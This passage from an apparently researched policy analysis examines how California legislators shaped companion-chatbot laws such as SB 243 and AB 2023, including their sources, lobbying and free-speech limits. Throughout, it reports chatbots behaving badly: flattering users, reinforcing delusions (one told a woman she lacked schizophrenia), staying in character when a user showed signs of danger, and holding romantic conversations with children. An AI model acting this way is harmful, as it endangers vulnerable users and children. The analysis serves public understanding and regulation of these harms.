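The law should require better detection if a chatbot misses signs of danger, and require it to drop the persona if it responds to them in character. SB 243's crisis protocol centres on a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and has no provision on personas. It therefore fits the simplified account, in which the chatbot missed the signs, better than the full account, in which it responded to them in character.

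Even so, the error probably didn't determine the provision. Padilla added the protocol on 24 March, and two weeks later the Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted the exchanges in the right order, so legislators had a more accurate version for the bill's first hearing. A referral would also have been a reasonable response to what Setzer wrote in the earlier exchange. The New York Times had printed both conversations in October 2024, so it wasn't responsible for the simplified account, but advocates and the senator's office repeated the shorter version.

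### The sources behind AB 2023

The April 2026 analysis of AB 2023, the bill legislators later set aside in favour of SB 1119, has 58 footnotes. The count below classifies each one, including repeated citations of the same source.

| Type of source | Footnotes |
|---|---|
| News articles | 10 |
| Research papers on AI and its effects | 10 |
| Statutes and court rulings | 8 |
| Legal scholarship | 8 |
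| Companies' own pages and posts | 6 |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general | 5 |
| Report by Minnesota's attorney general | 4 |
| Technology sites and blogs | 2 |
| A newsletter | 2 |
| A press release from plaintiffs' lawyers | 2 |
| An open letter from advocacy groups | 1 |

News articles make up about a sixth of the footnotes, but they are the source for five of the eight cases of harm that staff list. Two of the other cases come from the lawyers' press release and one from the newsletter. Six of the eight come from allegations in lawsuits. The footnote for the Tumbler Ridge attack points to an article that staff never cite in full, so readers can't easily check it.

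Staff used research to explain how chatbots go wrong. They correctly distinguished sycophancy from hallucination, and explained that sycophancy arises when developers use human feedback to make a model helpful. They cited the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on how flattery affects people's judgement, and the feedback-loop account of delusions by Dohnány and colleagues. Most of the victims' stories came from the press, so an error in a news article could have misled legislators about a particular death, but it was less likely to mislead them about how sycophancy works.

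The staff made technical errors of their own. They wrote that a model with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters could fit on a thumb drive. Even at one byte per parameter, it would need 1.8 terabytes, more than most thumb drives hold. No provision depends on that error. More seriously, they described chatbots as predicting whichever token is most likely to "keep the child engaged". Predicting text and holding attention are different goals, and the staff did not confuse them when they described training a few pages earlier.

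Staff did rely on one misleading headline in the analysis, when discussing free speech. They cited a Courthouse News story headlined "Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment", and wrote that the judge in the Garcia case had rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence. She had only declined to rule, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. This error would have encouraged legislators to regulate what chatbots write, so it can't explain why a law does too little. Staff also had other support for their position, including articles by law professors and an opinion by a Supreme Court justice.

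### The attorneys general's letter

Legislators also had a detailed warning from law enforcement before they drafted AB 2023. On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and called for 16 safeguards, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in full.

Several of them address training and release. Companies would write policies on sycophancy and train the people who rate replies to apply those policies. They would test models for sycophancy before release, recall a model if they could not stop its dangerous outputs, and separate safety decisions from revenue decisions. They would also notify users who had received potentially harmful outputs of this kind.

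The letter has weaknesses as evidence. It lists disturbing conversations that parents had reported, but the committee's extracts do not show whether anyone had verified them. "Delusional outputs" is also a poor term, since a delusion is a person's fixed belief. It might mean text that a model makes up or text that supports a user's delusion, and these problems need different fixes.

But the attorneys general had identified sycophancy in their letter and directed some of their proposals at its source. AB 2023, as the committee described it in April, restricted sycophantic replies to children and required companies to assess and reduce risks, but it contained no duty to train raters or recall a model. Its sponsors had the letter when they chose these provisions, so ignorance of what causes sycophancy is a poor explanation for why they left out the training proposals.

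### Free speech and enforcement

American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. The EFF argued that the limits on rewards would have to pass the strictest test, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use narrowly drawn means. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults. Padilla also raised possible constitutional problems with his own bill in July 2025, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

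Legislators have a legal reason to choose disclosure even when they doubt that it will help much. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that courts apply a more lenient test when a state requires factual, uncontroversial disclosures, and it expected the notice that a chatbot is not human to survive a challenge. A rule against agreeing with a user's false beliefs would probably be more useful but harder to defend in court.

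Free-speech concerns could also explain the change to the annual reports. In the same analysis, staff compared the reports with those required by a California law on how social media companies handled hate speech and other controversial content. A federal appeals court had blocked parts of that law in 2024. Staff noted that Padilla wanted to refine the reporting duty, and the final version requires companies to count their referrals instead of users' statements about suicide. TechNet had also objected to the reports, so its opposition and the free-speech concerns may both have contributed.

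This explanation is incomplete, because the EFF objected to three provisions on free-speech grounds and only the limits on rewards were removed. The law kept the crisis protocol and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

Some duties are also easier to enforce than others. Anyone with an account can check whether a notice appears, but checking how a company trained its model requires the company's records. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, opposed AB 2023, saying its ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague for companies to comply with. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition, another opponent, made a similar complaint about the duty to assess "severe" psychological harm to a "reasonable child", because children differ so much in development and resilience.

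The April 2026 version of AB 2023 covered validation whose "primary purpose or effect" was to increase engagement, so a prosecutor would not have needed to prove intent. A later version required that purpose, which made the rule harder to enforce. The reason for the change is unclear, but the staff's account of how sycophancy arises had been correct from the start.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill, AB 1064, which the legislature passed in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, among other harms. This targeted the chatbot's conduct more directly than a notice does. Newsom accepted that the harm was real, calling the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent", but he thought the bill was so broad that it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether.

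### Older laws and lawsuits as models

Legislators often start from laws they already have. California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2018, when the concern was bots that deceived people to sell goods or influence votes. The first draft of SB 243 also included a disclosure requirement. The first committee analysis does not mention the Belgian man who, according to later analyses, came to believe that Eliza was a real person. His story therefore appears to have been used to support the requirement rather than to have prompted it.

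The limits on rewards resemble earlier thinking about social media. California's paediatricians supported them because "variable reward" mechanisms had long increased use of other digital products. Common Sense Media (2025) also praised the bill's restrictions on engagement tactics in February 2025. Feeds and games often give rewards at unpredictable intervals. A chatbot might do something similar by sending unprompted messages such as "I miss you", an example the Privacy Committee gave. However, the limits would not have covered a model that only agreed with everything a user wrote.

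AB 2023 borrowed more openly from existing laws. Its default limits on notifications during certain hours resemble those in a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Its test for excessive sycophancy is whether a reply is likely to impair the user's autonomy, which comes from the definition of "dark patterns" in the state's privacy law. Reusing legal language saves drafting time, and courts may already have interpreted it. But drafters can also carry over assumptions about a different technology.

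Lawsuits were another model for legislation. Megan Garcia appeared with Padilla at a press conference on SB 243 and testified at several hearings. The final law's main duties correspond closely to her complaint, which alleges sexual role-play with a child and an inadequate response to talk of suicide. A law modeled on one lawsuit may deal well with that family's allegations and miss faults in other products. That could help explain why SB 243 has no rule against confirming delusions, but Garcia could have influenced the bill just as much if every article about her son had been accurate.

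### Industry influence

Industry lobbying is the best documented explanation for provisions that became narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that most of the amendments planned for AB 2023 and SB 1119 were "responsive to the industry coalition's concerns". One clarified that the bill protected only children. Another let companies apply the protections to all users instead of checking ages. Some amendments went against the coalition's interests, such as one that cut the time for notifying a parent from 24 hours to 12.

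Companies also lobbied hard on AB 1064. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that no opponent had ever before hired new lobbyists "at the last minute" to fight her. Her remark is evidence of pressure, but the veto doesn't show that the pressure worked, because Newsom might have had the same objection without it. McQue reported that technology companies elsewhere have sought definitions that would exempt some of their main products.

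Industry sometimes supplied the starting point for legislation. AB 2023 and SB 1119 built on a ballot measure proposed by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which included age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions and audits. Children Now, an advocacy group, wrote that the measure had "numerous loopholes". The legislature added to the measure and changed it, so a weak provision in the final law didn't necessarily come from OpenAI.

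Lobbyists can also introduce errors. In its letter on AB 2023, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked legislators to wait and learn from SB 243, which it said "only goes into effect starting July 1, 2027". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) had announced, and only the annual reports start in July 2027. Believing the letter would have given legislators a reason to delay, but they passed SB 1119 that year anyway.

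But lobbying does not explain why SB 243 lacked rules on sycophancy, long conversations or personas. The January 2025 draft contained no such rules for companies to remove.

### Accurate reporting and its influence

Legislators read about sycophancy before OpenAI admitted to it. In August 2024, two researchers warned in MIT Technology Review that sycophantic companions could create an addictive "echo chamber of affection". The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the article at length on 8 April 2025, weeks before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. The researchers did not explain how training produces sycophancy, but the Privacy Committee did in July. Legislators had good information in this case but did not use it, and SB 243 became law in October without mentioning sycophancy.

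Reporters also described AI-associated delusions early. In June 2025, Futurism published relatives' accounts of people who had become delusional while using ChatGPT. One woman said her sister, who had schizophrenia, stopped taking her medication after the chatbot told her she didn't have the illness. The Privacy Committee quoted this account in July. OpenAI's post on how ChatGPT might reinforce the ideas of a user who had not slept followed in August. The woman's story was unverified and did not show why the chatbot had replied as it did, but it pointed to a real danger.

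In one case, good reporting seems to have helped keep a sound provision in the law. When TechNet argued that the bill should not cover general-purpose assistants, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a New York Times profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. Committee staff concluded that including such products was "essential", and the bill continued to cover them. The committee also cited other evidence, and Padilla had written the broad definition months earlier.

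A bill from January 2026 matched a news report more closely. Reuters had revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) cites that report in explaining the bill, which aimed to strengthen SB 243's limits on sexual content. SB 243 required only "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit "visual material" and against chatbots telling minors to engage in sexual conduct. SB 300 would have required companies to prevent such outputs, and would have extended the limits to explicit text by dropping the word "visual".

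The bill addressed the kind of conduct the reporters had found but didn't cover all of it, because a chatbot can write romantically to a child without being sexually explicit.
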